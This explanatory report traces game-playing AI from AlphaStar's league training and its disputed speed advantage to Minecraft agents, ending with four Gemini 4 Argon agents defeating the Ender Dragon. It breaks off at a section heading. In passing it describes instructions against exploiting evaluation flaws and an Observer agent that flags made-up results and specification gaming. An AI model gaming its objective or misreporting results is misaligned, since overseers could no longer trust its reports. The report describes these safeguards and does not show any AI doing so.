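| Scissors | 25% | −0.25 | +0.08 |

In this example, the reward for a move in the league equals one third minus the move's current share. Training therefore pushes the agent back toward equal shares, whichever move it favours.

This works only if the league already contains all three moves. In a league with only rock and paper players, an agent could always play paper and never lose. Somebody has to discover scissors, and DeepMind gave that job to two kinds of *exploiter*:

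- *Main agents* are the ones meant to become strong players. They spend 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on past players of every kind. The other 15% go to past exploiters and to old main agents that they can no longer beat.
- *Main exploiters* play only against the main agents and look for their weaknesses. When one beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league saves a copy and resets the exploiter to the imitation policy.
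- *League exploiters* look for strategies that beat every player in the league. They also add copies of themselves, with a 25% chance of a reset each time.

An exploiter does not need to be a good all-round player. DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar* compares exploiters to a friend who helps someone practise by exposing their flaws instead of trying to beat everyone. Among the saved players, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up only of main agents.

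The league had three main agents (one per race), three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Each of the 12 agents trained on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, with 16,000 games running at once, and the league saved almost 900 players during training. The agents used 384 chips in total, and a single chip would have needed about 46 years to do the same work. A finished agent can play using just one good consumer graphics card.

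Because exploiters account for nine of the 12 agents, they add a lot to the computation needed for training, as *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. That computation is hard to reduce. In *TStarBot-X* (2020), which tried league training on a smaller scale, exploiters with fewer training steps were too weak to keep up with the main agent, and the gap widened as training went on.

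### What the human data and the league contributed

DeepMind tested the parts of this recipe in shorter training runs with one map and only Protoss against Protoss. Each row below adds one thing to the row above, except that the first version had no human data at all:

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
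| Penalty for drifting from human play added | 1,400 |
| Human strategy summaries added | 1,540 |
| Main exploiters added | 1,693 |
| League exploiters added | 1,824 |

A bot that never does anything scores 0 on this scale, the game's "very easy" bot 418 and its Elite bot 603. (The paper's Elo formula differs from the usual one, and a 400-point lead here means winning about 73% of games.)

The agent trained without human data played worse than the very easy bot, although AlphaGo Zero had shown two years earlier that a program could master Go without human games. The runs were short, so they do not prove that StarCraft II is impossible to learn from scratch, but DeepMind thought a program had almost no chance of learning it without some prior knowledge.

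Starting from human play was not enough either. Reinforcement learning alone raised the imitation agent's rating by just 84 points, and adding the penalty raised it by another 380. Human data therefore mattered throughout training, and it may have helped more by showing the agent what was worth trying than by giving it a starting point.

The exploiters added 284 points to the main agents' rating, enough to win about two thirds of games against the version without them. They had a larger effect on how hard the league was to exploit. A measure of how well a whole league does with its best mix of players rose from 6% with main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters added and 62% with both kinds of exploiter.

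In another test, the circling appeared directly, as agents that trained only by self-play became strong but forgot how to beat some of their past versions. Their rating reached 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for agents that trained on a mixture of self-play and games against past players. But their average win rate against the past version they found hardest to beat was 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

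### The matches against TLO and MaNa

In December 2018, before DeepMind had developed this version of the league, an earlier version of AlphaStar played private matches against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won both 5–0. All the games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map. MaNa was one of the ten best Protoss players in the world, but TLO normally played Zerg. DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019, and many people who watched the replays thought the games had been unfair.

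The first complaint was that this version of AlphaStar did not have to move the camera. It received details of all visible units across the whole map at once, while human players see only one part of the map at a time.

The second and more heated complaint was about speed. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that announced the matches, gave AlphaStar's average as 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Five days later DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high because of rapid-fire hotkeys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. Slashdot's *Can DeepMind's AI Really Beat Human Starcraft II Champions?* quotes Ars Technica as saying that the limits on AlphaStar seemed to allow 50 actions in a single second.

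Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined the replays to see what the actions were. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at 495 actions per minute over five seconds, compared with 615 for MaNa. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and a building without giving any orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the middle of a battle, giving precise orders to individual units.

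Korzekwa then looked at 15 games between professionals. Their peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350 useful actions per minute, and he could not confidently credit anyone with more than 400 to 450. In the games AlphaStar won against MaNa, its combat peak was never much below 500. He concluded that speed had substantially influenced the match and was probably the main reason AlphaStar won. He judged by eye which actions belonged to combat and is not an expert player, but the gap is large.

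DeepMind had concluded instead that AlphaStar won through better decisions. Its best evidence was a new version that had to move a camera and was almost as strong as the old one on DeepMind's internal ratings. This reasonably answers the complaint about the camera but does not settle the one about speed. The new version also lost a live game to MaNa on the day of the announcement, after he found a way to exploit its poor handling of its units. It had trained for only seven days, so the loss does not show how much the camera mattered.

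Aleksi Pietikäinen, a critic whose argument Boing Boing summarised, suspected that the problem came from AlphaStar imitating human players, who click far more than they need to. In his view, DeepMind had to set generous limits to allow for these useless clicks, and the agent then learned to use the extra clicks for superhuman fighting. His explanation fits the replays, but the part about DeepMind's reasons is a guess.

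Some people did not think AlphaStar's speed was a fault. Canaan and colleagues cite the argument that a system meant to help with real problems should use whatever advantages it has. They themselves think no comparison between a human and an AI in a game can be completely fair.

### What DeepMind changed

After January, DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera view and a tighter cap of 22 actions in any five seconds. One of AlphaStar's actions can select units, give an order and choose a target, which the game may count as three actions, so the cap allowed up to 792 actions per minute by the game's count. Camera movements also counted toward the cap. On average, AlphaStar took 110 milliseconds to act on an observation and waited 370 milliseconds between observations.

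AlphaStar still did not see the game as a person does. It received a list of up to 512 units, including details that people have to remember or work out, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades. For enemy units outside the camera view, it got little more than the owner and position, but not the unit type. In a test of imitation agents, using the camera view lowered the win rate against the Elite bot from 96% to 87%.

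In its later online games as Protoss, AlphaStar averaged 187 effective actions per minute, compared with 165 for its opponents. At the 99.9th percentile, the figures were 503 for AlphaStar and 739 for people. Korzekwa's warning also applies here, since a person can produce a huge burst by holding down a key. But in the online replays he examined, which players believed showed AlphaStar, the fastest bursts were much slower than before and did not happen in combat.

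TLO, by then an adviser to the project and an author of the paper, thought the new version's control was excellent but in theory achievable by a human. DeepMind also found that doubling the cap in training lowered the agent's Elo from 1,540 to 1,411, while halving the cap lowered it by only four points. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an agent allowed more actions focuses on its fighting technique and learns fewer new strategies.

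### The Battle.net test

In the summer of 2019, AlphaStar played on Battle.net, the game's official online service. European players could opt in, but they were not told which opponent was AlphaStar because DeepMind wanted them to use their usual mix of strategies, according to *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, a notice from the game's publisher, Blizzard. AlphaStar did not learn from these games, and it played only on the four maps from its training that were still among the seven in use.

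DeepMind tested three stages of training. The imitation policy played 30 games with each race, and the agents from day 27 of the league played 60. That second test ended early because people had worked out which accounts were AlphaStar's. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, they noticed three accounts with exactly the same number of games. The final agents, from day 44, used several accounts and played 30 games with each race:

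| AlphaStar's race | Rating (MMR) | Ranked players below it | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 of 30 |

All three ratings are at Grandmaster level and place AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players in Europe. DeepMind estimated the ratings with Blizzard's formula, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 57% of games. With only 30 games, a record of 18 wins is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 42% to 75%, so the Terran and Zerg ratings are uncertain by roughly 250 points in either direction.

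Dave Churchill, an AI researcher who also reviewed the paper, told the same reporter that AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft program so far but was not close to a world champion and was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen. A newer version later won four of five exhibition games against Serral, the 2018 world champion, though it still placed its buildings badly.

The Battle.net test was not designed to find such weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues write that its conditions "do not directly measure [AlphaStar's] susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play." Opponents who did not know they were facing AlphaStar had no reason to look for its flaws, and little chance to use one again if they found it. TLO and MaNa also had little chance to reuse a flaw in the December matches, because they faced a different agent in every game.

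AlphaStar still had flaws. In the replays that Korzekwa examined, the suspected AlphaStar accounts sometimes walled themselves into their own base or kept using a tactic that was not working. The exploiters had searched for weaknesses for 44 days, but they started from human play and had limited time. KataGo's cyclic weakness had also survived a great deal of self-play.

A later project did test an agent against the same people many times. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for Generals.io, a simpler online strategy game. The agent won 189 of 256 games against the player whom the game's community considers the best ever, and 32 of 50 against another top player. The results for the final version of AlphaStar come from 90 games in all.

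## 2019 to September 2026: earlier attempts at Minecraft

For most of these years, the usual test of a Minecraft program was whether it could find a diamond. A player has to chop wood, craft a table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a stone pickaxe, then mine and smelt iron for an iron one, because a stone pickaxe cannot collect diamonds. Expert players find a diamond in 20 to 30 minutes, according to Scientific American. Finishing the game by killing the dragon takes much longer. In the October 2026 run, Argon's agents had diamonds within two hours and needed another 25 hours to finish.

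Researchers first trained neural networks on Minecraft, as DeepMind had done with StarCraft II. From 2023, many instead connected the game to language models already trained on text about it.

### Training networks to find a diamond

A program that presses buttons at random has almost no chance of completing even the first step. Breaking a log with bare hands takes three seconds, or 60 game time steps, and releasing the button resets the progress. A policy that presses the button half the time, independently at each time step, has a chance of $0.5^{60}$, about one in $10^{18}$, of holding it long enough.

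To get around this, William Guss and the other organisers of the 2019 MineRL competition gave entrants about 60 million frames of recorded human play. Entrants could also let their programs practise, but only for 8 million frames (under five days of game time), and training was limited to four days on one GPU. The programs received a 64-by-64-pixel image and the player's inventory, and they could craft an item with a single command instead of arranging ingredients in a menu.

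No team's program found a diamond in the 15 minutes allowed per game. A log earned 1 point, a diamond earned 1,024, and each item along the way earned something in between. The winning entry averaged about 62 points, less than the 99 for a game that got as far as a furnace and a stone pickaxe. The organizers deliberately set tight limits on practice and computing power because the competition was about learning from little data, so the result did not show what programs could achieve with more of either.

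OpenAI used far more data in *Video PreTraining* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022). A great deal of Minecraft footage is online, but it does not show which keys the players pressed, and imitation learning requires that information. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours, recorded their keys and mouse movements, and trained a network on these recordings to infer a player's actions from any video. Inferring actions is easier than playing because the network can look at later frames. For example, if a block cracks and then breaks, the player must have been holding down the attack button.

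OpenAI used this network to label the online footage, then trained a policy to imitate the players. The footage contained more than 70,000 hours of gameplay, according to Popular Science's *Why researchers are teaching AI to play Minecraft*. The policy's only input was the screen, at 128 by 128 pixels. It operated a virtual mouse and keyboard 20 times a second, so it had to drag items around the crafting menu as people do.

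Imitation produced a policy that could chop trees and craft a table but seldom got much further. OpenAI then added reinforcement learning, with rewards for the items leading to a diamond pickaxe and a penalty, much like AlphaStar's, for diverging from the imitation policy. The final version found diamonds in 20% of ten-minute games and crafted a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds, in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal managed 15% and 12%. When OpenAI ran the same reinforcement learning from random weights, the policy earned almost no reward, so human data was as important here as it had been in StarCraft II.

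DreamerV3 managed without any human play. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues described it in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025). It learns mostly inside its own model of the game. As DreamerV3 plays, it trains a network, the *world model*, that condenses what it observes into a list of numbers, the state $s_t$, and predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and action. Training then starts from states that came up in real play and lets the world model run on by itself for 15 steps. A policy picks the actions and the model supplies the consequences, without Minecraft running at all. A further network, the *critic*, estimates the reward still to come, $v(s)$. The score for each imagined step is

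$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R_{t+1}\big]$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $\gamma = 0.997$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\lambda = 0.95$ sets how far to rely on the rest of the imagined sequence instead of on the critic. At the last step, the critic's estimate stands in for everything that would follow. Training makes an action more likely if its score is higher than the critic expected. MuZero also learned a model of its games, but it searched that model before every move. DreamerV3 uses its model only in training and plays directly from its policy.

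Each imagined sequence covers 15 steps, or three quarters of a second of Minecraft, which is too short to contain a whole search for a diamond. The critic has to estimate the rewards that come later, and $\gamma$ limits how far ahead those estimates reach. A reward 1,000 steps (50 seconds) away counts for $0.997^{1000}$, or about 5%, of its full value, and a diamond 20 minutes away counts for practically nothing. Intermediate rewards therefore mattered a great deal, and Hafner's team gave one point for each of 12 items, from the first log to the diamond. They also reset the game every 30 minutes so that the program would learn general rules instead of the features of one world.

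Every DreamerV3 training run found a diamond at some point, and no other algorithm in the comparison did. Hafner told Scientific American that finding at least one takes about nine days of continuous play. OpenAI's 20% is a share of games played by a finished policy, so it isn't comparable with these results. DreamerV3 also had easier controls. It chose from a short list of commands, with one command per recipe, and the researchers made blocks break faster so that the policy would not have to hold a button down for seconds.

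Like MuZero, DreamerV3 is a general method. It used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to controlling simulated robots, but trained new weights for each.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, did not practise in the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a much larger world model on about 2,500 hours of OpenAI's contractor recordings. The policy first imitated the contractors, then improved through reinforcement learning entirely inside the model. In the actual game, using an ordinary mouse and keyboard, it crafted an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long games and found a diamond in 0.7%. OpenAI's policy did far better, but it had practised an enormous amount in Minecraft itself. Without such practice, Dreamer 4 could not discover where its model of the game was wrong.

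DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) falls between a specialised system like AlphaStar and an unmodified general model like Argon. It is a version of Gemini, DeepMind's general model, with a lot of further training on human play from many 3D games. It plays from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. It completed about 65% of test tasks in the games it had trained on, compared with 31% for the first SIMA. DeepMind kept Minecraft out of the training to test whether the skills carried over to an unfamiliar game. SIMA 2 did better there than its predecessor, but the tasks were short instructions, far short of the full series of steps needed to defeat the dragon.

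### From a library of videos to Voyager

Linxi Fan and colleagues, who released MineDojo in 2022, started from the observation that people have already written down or filmed most of what a Minecraft player needs to know. MineDojo combined more than 3,000 tasks described in ordinary language with a large collection of videos, wiki pages and forum posts, according to The Decoder's *Minecraft and the unreasonable effectiveness of data*. The researchers used the videos to train a network, MineCLIP, to judge how well a clip matches a sentence. MineCLIP could then reward an agent for following an instruction, so nobody had to write a separate reward for each task.

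Most of the tasks were short, but Fan and colleagues also named a few long-term goals, such as defeating the Ender Dragon after starting in a new world with no items.

Several of the same researchers then built an agent without training a model to play. *Voyager* (2023) describes an agent that plays by having GPT-4, OpenAI's language model at the time, write JavaScript programs for Mineflayer. The researchers did not change GPT-4's weights, and the agent stored what it learned during a run as code.

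Voyager works in a loop:

1. One request to GPT-4 asks for the next task. It includes the player's inventory, health, surroundings and past successes and failures, and sets the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible. A player with a stone pickaxe and some iron ore nearby might get the task of mining iron. The researchers call this the *automatic curriculum*.
2. Another request asks for a program that does the task. It includes the five most relevant programs that Voyager has already saved.
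3. Mineflayer runs the program and returns messages about the game and any errors.
4. A separate request asks GPT-4 whether the task is complete and, if it is not, what went wrong. The answer goes into the next attempt. After four failed attempts, Voyager moves on to another task.
5. If the program worked, Voyager saves it in a *skill library* with a short description, so that later requests can find it.

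Programs in the library can call each other. A simplified, invented example for a wooden pickaxe would look like this:

```
async function craftWoodenPickaxe(bot) {
  await mineBlock(bot, "oak_log", 3);
  await craftItem(bot, "oak_planks", 3);
  await craftItem(bot, "crafting_table", 1);
  await placeItem(bot, "crafting_table",
                  bot.entity.position.offset(1, 0, 0));
  await craftItem(bot, "stick", 1);
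  await craftItem(bot, "wooden_pickaxe", 1);
}
```

Once this works, a program for a stone pickaxe can begin by calling it. The six lines also get past the first tree, where the earlier programs had got stuck, because `mineBlock` finds a log, walks to it and holds the button for as long as necessary. GPT-4 never has to specify individual key presses.

The researchers ran Voyager three times and compared it with AutoGPT, a program that has a language model split a goal into smaller ones, which they adapted to Minecraft. They counted how many rounds of requests each needed to reach a new level of tools, on average:

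| Tools | AutoGPT | Voyager without its skill library | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 92 | 7 | 6 |
| Stone | 94 | 9 | 11 |
| Iron | 135 | 29 | 21 |
| Diamond | never | never | 102 (one run of three) |

The skill library made little difference to the early tools and seems to have helped later, when programs could build on one another, though three runs are too few to be sure. The curriculum mattered more. When the researchers replaced it with random tasks, Voyager discovered 93% fewer different items, because many of the tasks were impossible when Voyager received them. Without the step that checks for success, it discovered 73% fewer.

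The library also helped in a new world, where Voyager started with an empty inventory and completed four new tasks within 50 rounds, including making a diamond pickaxe and a compass. Its weights were the same as before the first run, so anything it had learned from experience must have been in the saved code.

### What people had written for the language models

Voyager did not train on Minecraft, but people had prepared a good deal for it. The researchers wrote helper functions for mining, crafting, exploring, smelting and fighting, such as `mineBlock` and `craftItem`, and showed GPT-4 examples of how to use them. They also designed the loop of separate requests for tasks, code and criticism, and chose which facts about the game each request contained. Voyager could not see, so when the researchers had it build a Nether portal and a house, people looked at the results and told it what to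 correct.

Argon's agents had no helpers of this kind in October 2026 and wrote their own.

The planners that appeared alongside or after Voyager differed mainly in how much of the playing their designers left to the language model. In DEPS (2023), a language model broke a goal into steps and revised the plan after a failure, while a trained policy carried out the steps. It obtained a diamond in 0.59% of games. JARVIS-1 (2023) added a memory of plans that had worked and also passed its steps to a trained policy, which used a mouse and keyboard. It made a diamond pickaxe in 12.5% of hour-long games.

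*Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reported by far the highest success rate, obtaining a diamond in 67.5% of games. Its system also collected every item in the technology tree of the Overworld, the dimension where players start. The system's language model could look up recipes and advice in text taken from the Minecraft wiki. It chose actions such as "mine" and "craft" from a list, and hand-written programs carried them out. The paper compares its 67.5% with the 20% for OpenAI's *Video PreTraining*, but the two systems were doing very different tasks. OpenAI's policy had to recognise a tree in the image, aim at it and hold down the mouse button. The *Ghost in the Minecraft* system received descriptions of the blocks around it and could leave the aiming to a program. Its higher score is good evidence that planning was no longer the main obstacle to obtaining a diamond, but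 little evidence of which system played better.

None of these systems finished the game. Faldor and colleagues note that the longest tasks reported for language-model agents mostly involved the Overworld's technology tree, such as making diamond tools. A player with those tools still has to get through the Nether, the stronghold and the End. One death in the wrong place can also destroy hours of work, a risk that seldom matters in a half-hour search for a diamond.

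### How far agents had come by September 2026

When DreamerV3 appeared in *Nature* in 2025, Jeff Clune, who had worked on *Video PreTraining*, told Scientific American that killing the Ender Dragon was an even bigger target for AI.

More than a year later, Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, published on 16 September 2026, reports that the model got further than any other in the test. It had collected valuable items for the end of the game and put them all in one chest. Then a creeper, a monster that explodes near players, blew up the chest and Astra's bed. A bed sets where a player returns after dying, so Astra lost its return point as well as its items.

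Astra later spent several hours only farming potatoes. Tom's Hardware compares this to a person losing motivation, but the model's actions alone can't show that it lost motivation. The more useful finding is that a model could play well for days, keep everything in one place, and fail to recover after losing it all. Better knowledge of recipes would not have helped it recover much.

The article also quotes Vals as saying that Astra had got further in Minecraft than any other AI system. That claim was a day out of date when the article was published.

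### The two community dragon kills

On 15 September 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 killed the Ender Dragon on Normal difficulty. The agent was part of a hobby project called *Mine AI MCP*, published with its code and a dataset under the name AI Bengineering. Faldor and colleagues describe it in their paper as a single agent that called 37 high-level Minecraft tools.

Tools at that level can help a model the way `mineBlock` helped GPT-4. The model decides what to do next, and a program that a person wrote and tested turns the decision into movements. Opus 5 still had to choose the right tools in the right order over a long game and recover when something went wrong. But the tools could spare it much of the programming that Argon's agents had to do themselves.

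The other project, by R. Malde, pairs a planner with a model that selects actions. Its title, *Astra and JEV Minecraft agent*, suggests that GPT-6 Astra did the planning. Malde created the repository on 20 September. The agent played on Peaceful difficulty and on a fixed seed used for speedruns. A *seed* is the number Minecraft uses to generate a world, so a player who knows it can know in advance where everything is.

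These two settings may remove most of the game. On Peaceful, monsters do not appear, including the blazes and Endermen whose drops make Eyes of Ender. The simplest other way into the End is to find a stronghold whose portal already contains all twelve eyes. Each of the portal's twelve frames has a 10% chance of starting with an eye, so a random portal has a $0.1^{12}$, or one in a trillion, chance of being complete. People can find such a world by searching through seeds with a computer, but an agent in a random world has almost no chance of finding one. If Malde used such a seed, his agent skipped the blazes, the pearls and the making of the eyes, which took Argon's team many hours. The agent would still have to fight the dragon, but the dragon would do it no damage.

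This report relies mainly on DeepMind's short descriptions of both projects, and DeepMind had an interest in showing how its own run differed. But the differences it lists are specific, and one of the conditions reflects well on a rival, because the Opus 5 agent played on Normal, where monsters do more damage than on the Easy setting DeepMind chose.

### What remains of "first"

Faldor and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, their run was "the first end-to-end autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents". They add in the same sentence that the agents used only the standard Mineflayer library, without seeds scouted in advance or other game-specific tools written by people. These could be conditions that the claim depends on, or just details about a run that was first regardless.

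The claim is wrong if read broadly. The paper itself calls both community projects "end-to-end dragon kills", and the Opus 5 run is enough to disprove the claim because it used a harder setting than DeepMind's. Malde's run is a weaker counterexample because of the seed and the missing monsters.

Programs without any language model had finished the game even earlier, so a computer finishing Minecraft by itself was not new in 2026. The developers of AltoClef, a hand-written Minecraft bot, date its first fully autonomous win to May 2021. Sportskeeda describes another bot, by a Reddit user called Yanniway, that kills the dragon. Whether such bots count as AI agents depends on the definition. AltoClef's developers wrote the route through the game into the program, so it did not have to plan as Voyager or Argon did, and most AI researchers would exclude it for that reason.

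The narrow reading is much better supported. Neither community project meets its conditions, since the Opus 5 agent had 37 high-level tools and Malde's agent played on a chosen seed. DeepMind's agents started in a random world and wrote every program they ran, and no earlier run is known to have finished Minecraft with so little prepared for it. On this reading, "first" depends on how much of the work people had already done, which is also the main difference between Argon's agents and Voyager.

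## October 2026: how four Gemini 4 Argon agents finished Minecraft

The four players were named janesick, gyldenia, auratian and bulicame. All ran on Gemini 4 Argon with the same tools and instructions, so the differences between them came from chance and what happened to each one during the run.

DeepMind put the four agents in a randomly generated world in Minecraft Java Edition 1.20.4, in survival mode on Easy difficulty. Easy weakens monsters' attacks and stops hunger from killing a player. Cheat commands were off, and nobody gave the agents any input after they started. Researchers could watch a live dashboard and pause or stop the run, but Faldor and colleagues report that there was never a reason to do so.

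### Playing by writing programs

Each agent worked on its own cloud machine, with the tools it uses for software work: a code workspace with version control, a shell for typing commands, a file editor and web search. It acted in the game by repeating five steps:

1. The agent writes a short JavaScript program.
2. A command-line client sends the program to the game server, where it controls the agent's player through Mineflayer.
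3. The program runs until it finishes or reaches a time limit that the agent has chosen (60 seconds by default).
4. The client prints whatever the program logged and returned, along with any new chat from the other players.
5. The agent reads this text and decides what to write next.

Half of the programs ran for less than 33.5 seconds. Each player had a program running only about 40% of the time, and the agents spent the rest reading results, thinking and writing code. Minecraft does not pause during this time, so a monster could attack a player whose agent was still writing code.

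The same loop made chat slow. An agent saw new messages only when a program returned its output, so an agent running a long program could not read a warning until that program ended.

According to *Mineflayer*, PrismarineJS's documentation for its library of the same name, a program can look up the blocks and creatures around the player, read the player's health and inventory, walk, dig, build, attack, craft, use chests and chat. Finding a particular type of block takes milliseconds. Mineflayer reads the data that the server sends to a player's computer, which the ordinary game turns into a picture. That data includes the blocks hidden behind rock, the dragon's health and a number for what the dragon is doing, which human players have to judge by watching it.

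The pathfinding plugin, according to its documentation, *Mineflayer-pathfinder*, uses A\*, a standard method for finding the cheapest route between two places. For every spot $n$ that it might pass through, A\* adds up

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of the route so far and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the cost still to come. It always extends the route with the lowest total. As long as $h$ never overestimates, the first complete route it finds is also the cheapest. Breaking or placing a block adds to the cost, so the plugin will dig through a wall if that is cheaper than going around it. It can also swim, jump over gaps, avoid chosen creatures, climb by stacking blocks under the player, and plan again when the terrain changes.

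An agent could therefore write "go to these coordinates" and get a lot of skilled movement without programming it. But neither the library nor the plugin contains a plan for the game, such as instructions to look for blazes or an explanation of what to do with the rods.

DeepMind gave the agents only one of the many Mineflayer plugins that volunteers have published, the one for pathfinding. The others include plugins that eat automatically, fight, or place and break the crystals that heal the dragon. The agents' programs could store values for later programs to use but could not write files or start other processes on the server.

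### Instructions, memory and the Observer

The objective, described in one paragraph, was to defeat the Ender Dragon, starting from the point where players first appear in the world. This was the only criterion of success. The agents could meet it by any means "within the rules of survival mode" and decide for themselves how to share the work. A separate note listed the members of the team.

The other instructions were mostly the same ones that these agents get for any environment. They asked each agent to:

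- observe before acting, and check the result afterwards
- try out new tools on short tasks before relying on them
- build tools when doing things by hand was too slow or unreliable
- write down mechanics, strategies and workarounds, so that no obstacle had to be solved twice
- keep working while background jobs ran
- report honestly, and pursue the objective instead of exploiting flaws in the environment or its evaluation.

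A short description of the environment explained how to run code and use the chat, and where to find Mineflayer's documentation and the server's records.

Writing things down mattered because a language model works only from its *context*, the text it receives with each request, which has limited length. When the context became too long, the agent condensed it, which can lose details. Each agent also had a memory that lasted the whole run, part of it private and part readable by the whole team. Agents were instructed to save anything there that they would need after condensing their context, such as unfinished work and next steps.

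A fifth copy of the agent, the Observer, followed the game but never played. It had to check the players' claims against the record before repeating them in its live report. It also had to flag any made-up results or *specification gaming*, satisfying an objective through a loophole such as a flaw in the scoring. It could step in if the environment broke, such as when a tool stopped working, but could not help with strategy.

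### From bare hands to the Nether

The team reached the main steps at these times, counted from the first program:

| Step | Time into the run |
|---|---|
| Stone tools | 0 h 06 min |
| Iron tools and a bucket | 0 h 14 min |
| Flint and steel | 1 h 04 min |
| Nether portal | 1 h 42 min |
| Nether fortress | 2 h 57 min |
| Ender pearls | 3 h 06 min |
| Blaze rods | 4 h 17 min |
| Eyes of Ender | 10 h 43 min |
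| Stronghold portal open | 13 h 17 min |
| Arrival in the End | 13 h 33 min |
| All ten crystals destroyed | 26 h 34 min |
| Dragon dead | 27 h 14 min |

Two stages made up about 70% of the run. The agents took six and a half hours to get from their first blaze rods to their first Eyes of Ender, and 13 hours to destroy the last crystal after arriving in the End.

Ten minutes in, janesick proposed roles for the team in the chat. Less than a minute later, auratian answered with a different plan, and gyldenia replied "Copy that!" The agents soon settled into roles. gyldenia looked for food, beds and flint, bulicame dug for diamonds, janesick smelted iron and made tools, and auratian prepared the Nether portal.

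The portal frame is made of obsidian, which forms when water meets lava. auratian found 55 blocks of lava in a village, where the team set up its first base, while gyldenia collected bread, flint and buckets. janesick placed the last obsidian block, and auratian lit the frame two seconds later. A single player would have had to do these jobs one after another.

### Six hours with the blaze powder

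Making twelve Eyes of Ender takes twelve ender pearls and twelve portions of blaze powder. In the Nether, janesick found a fortress with a spawner, a block that keeps producing blazes. The other three agents went to a forest where Endermen live.

An Enderman teleports toward a player who looks at it, and it hits hard. The three agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high, too low for Endermen, which are almost three blocks tall. The Endermen still approached, and the agents could attack them from under the roof. After five and a half hours of play, the agents' shared chest held 15 pearls.

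Getting the powder home was much harder. A player who dies drops everything they are carrying, and fire or an explosion can destroy the items before anyone retrieves them. The team lost twelve portions of powder when janesick burned to death while carrying them. On another occasion, a Ghast, a flying monster that shoots fireballs, destroyed a pile of dropped items.

The agents improved the route as they went, building a shelter called the South Pillbox beside the blaze spawner and a bridge across a lava lake. When a Ghast blew a hole in the bridge, they patched it with basalt. After the fireball destroyed the items, auratian posted a rule for the team, and two minutes later janesick posted the underlying cause and a fix. Even so, the team did not get its first Eyes of Ender until more than six hours after its first blaze rods.

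### Finding the stronghold with two throws

A thrown eye shows the direction of the nearest stronghold but not the distance. Mineflayer could not look up the stronghold's location, because the server sends a player only the nearby part of the world. janesick threw two eyes from different places and calculated where their paths would cross.

The program recorded each eye's position every 50 milliseconds while it flew, and worked out a direction from the recorded points. Minecraft gives horizontal positions as $x$ (east) and $z$ (south), and one block is a metre wide. janesick threw the first eye from $(17.5, -164.5)$, and it flew in the direction $(0.3237, -0.9461)$, which is north and somewhat east. The stronghold therefore had to be somewhere near the line

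$$(x, z) = (17.5 + 0.3237\,t_1,\ \ -164.5 - 0.9461\,t_1)$$

where $t_1$ is the distance from the throw. A second throw from $(x_2, z_2)$ in direction $(a, b)$ gives a second line, and the two lines cross where

$$17.5 + 0.3237\,t_1 = x_2 + a\,t_2$$
$$-164.5 - 0.9461\,t_1 = z_2 + b\,t_2$$

These are two equations with two unknowns, the distances $t_1$ and $t_2$ along each line. Eliminating $t_2$ gives

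$$t_1 = \frac{a\,(z_2 + 164.5) - b\,(x_2 - 17.5)}{-0.9461\,a - 0.3237\,b}$$

If the two lines are almost parallel, the denominator of this fraction is close to zero and the answer is useless, so janesick's program checked for that before dividing.

The lines crossed at $(432, -1376)$, about 1,280 metres along the first line. The portal room was actually at $(463, -1406)$, which is 31 metres further east and 30 metres further north. The error was therefore

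$$\sqrt{31^2 + 30^2} \approx 43 \text{ metres}$$

From the site of the first throw, the direction to the portal room differed by less than one degree from the direction the eye flew. Some of that difference may not be measurement error, since the eye flies toward the stronghold and the portal room is only one part of it. Small errors in direction matter most when the two throws are close together, because the lines then meet at a narrow angle, so there was good reason to record the flight so precisely.

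janesick had the crossing point 10 hours and 46 minutes into the run, three minutes after the team got its first eyes. A person could do the same calculation with a calculator, but an agent that plays by writing code has an obvious advantage here, since it can measure the flight and solve the equations in one program.

Carrying the eyes 1.3 km to the stronghold took much longer than finding it, and the team almost lost them on the way. auratian drowned 8 metres from bulicame while carrying all twelve. Dropped items disappear after a few minutes, so janesick and auratian both told bulicame where to look and by when. bulicame recovered them all with two and a half minutes left. A month earlier, GPT-6 Astra had played alone and never recovered from losing its chest of valuables. Argon's team had a second player nearby and could probably have made more eyes, though that might have taken hours.

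### Nearly 14 hours in the End

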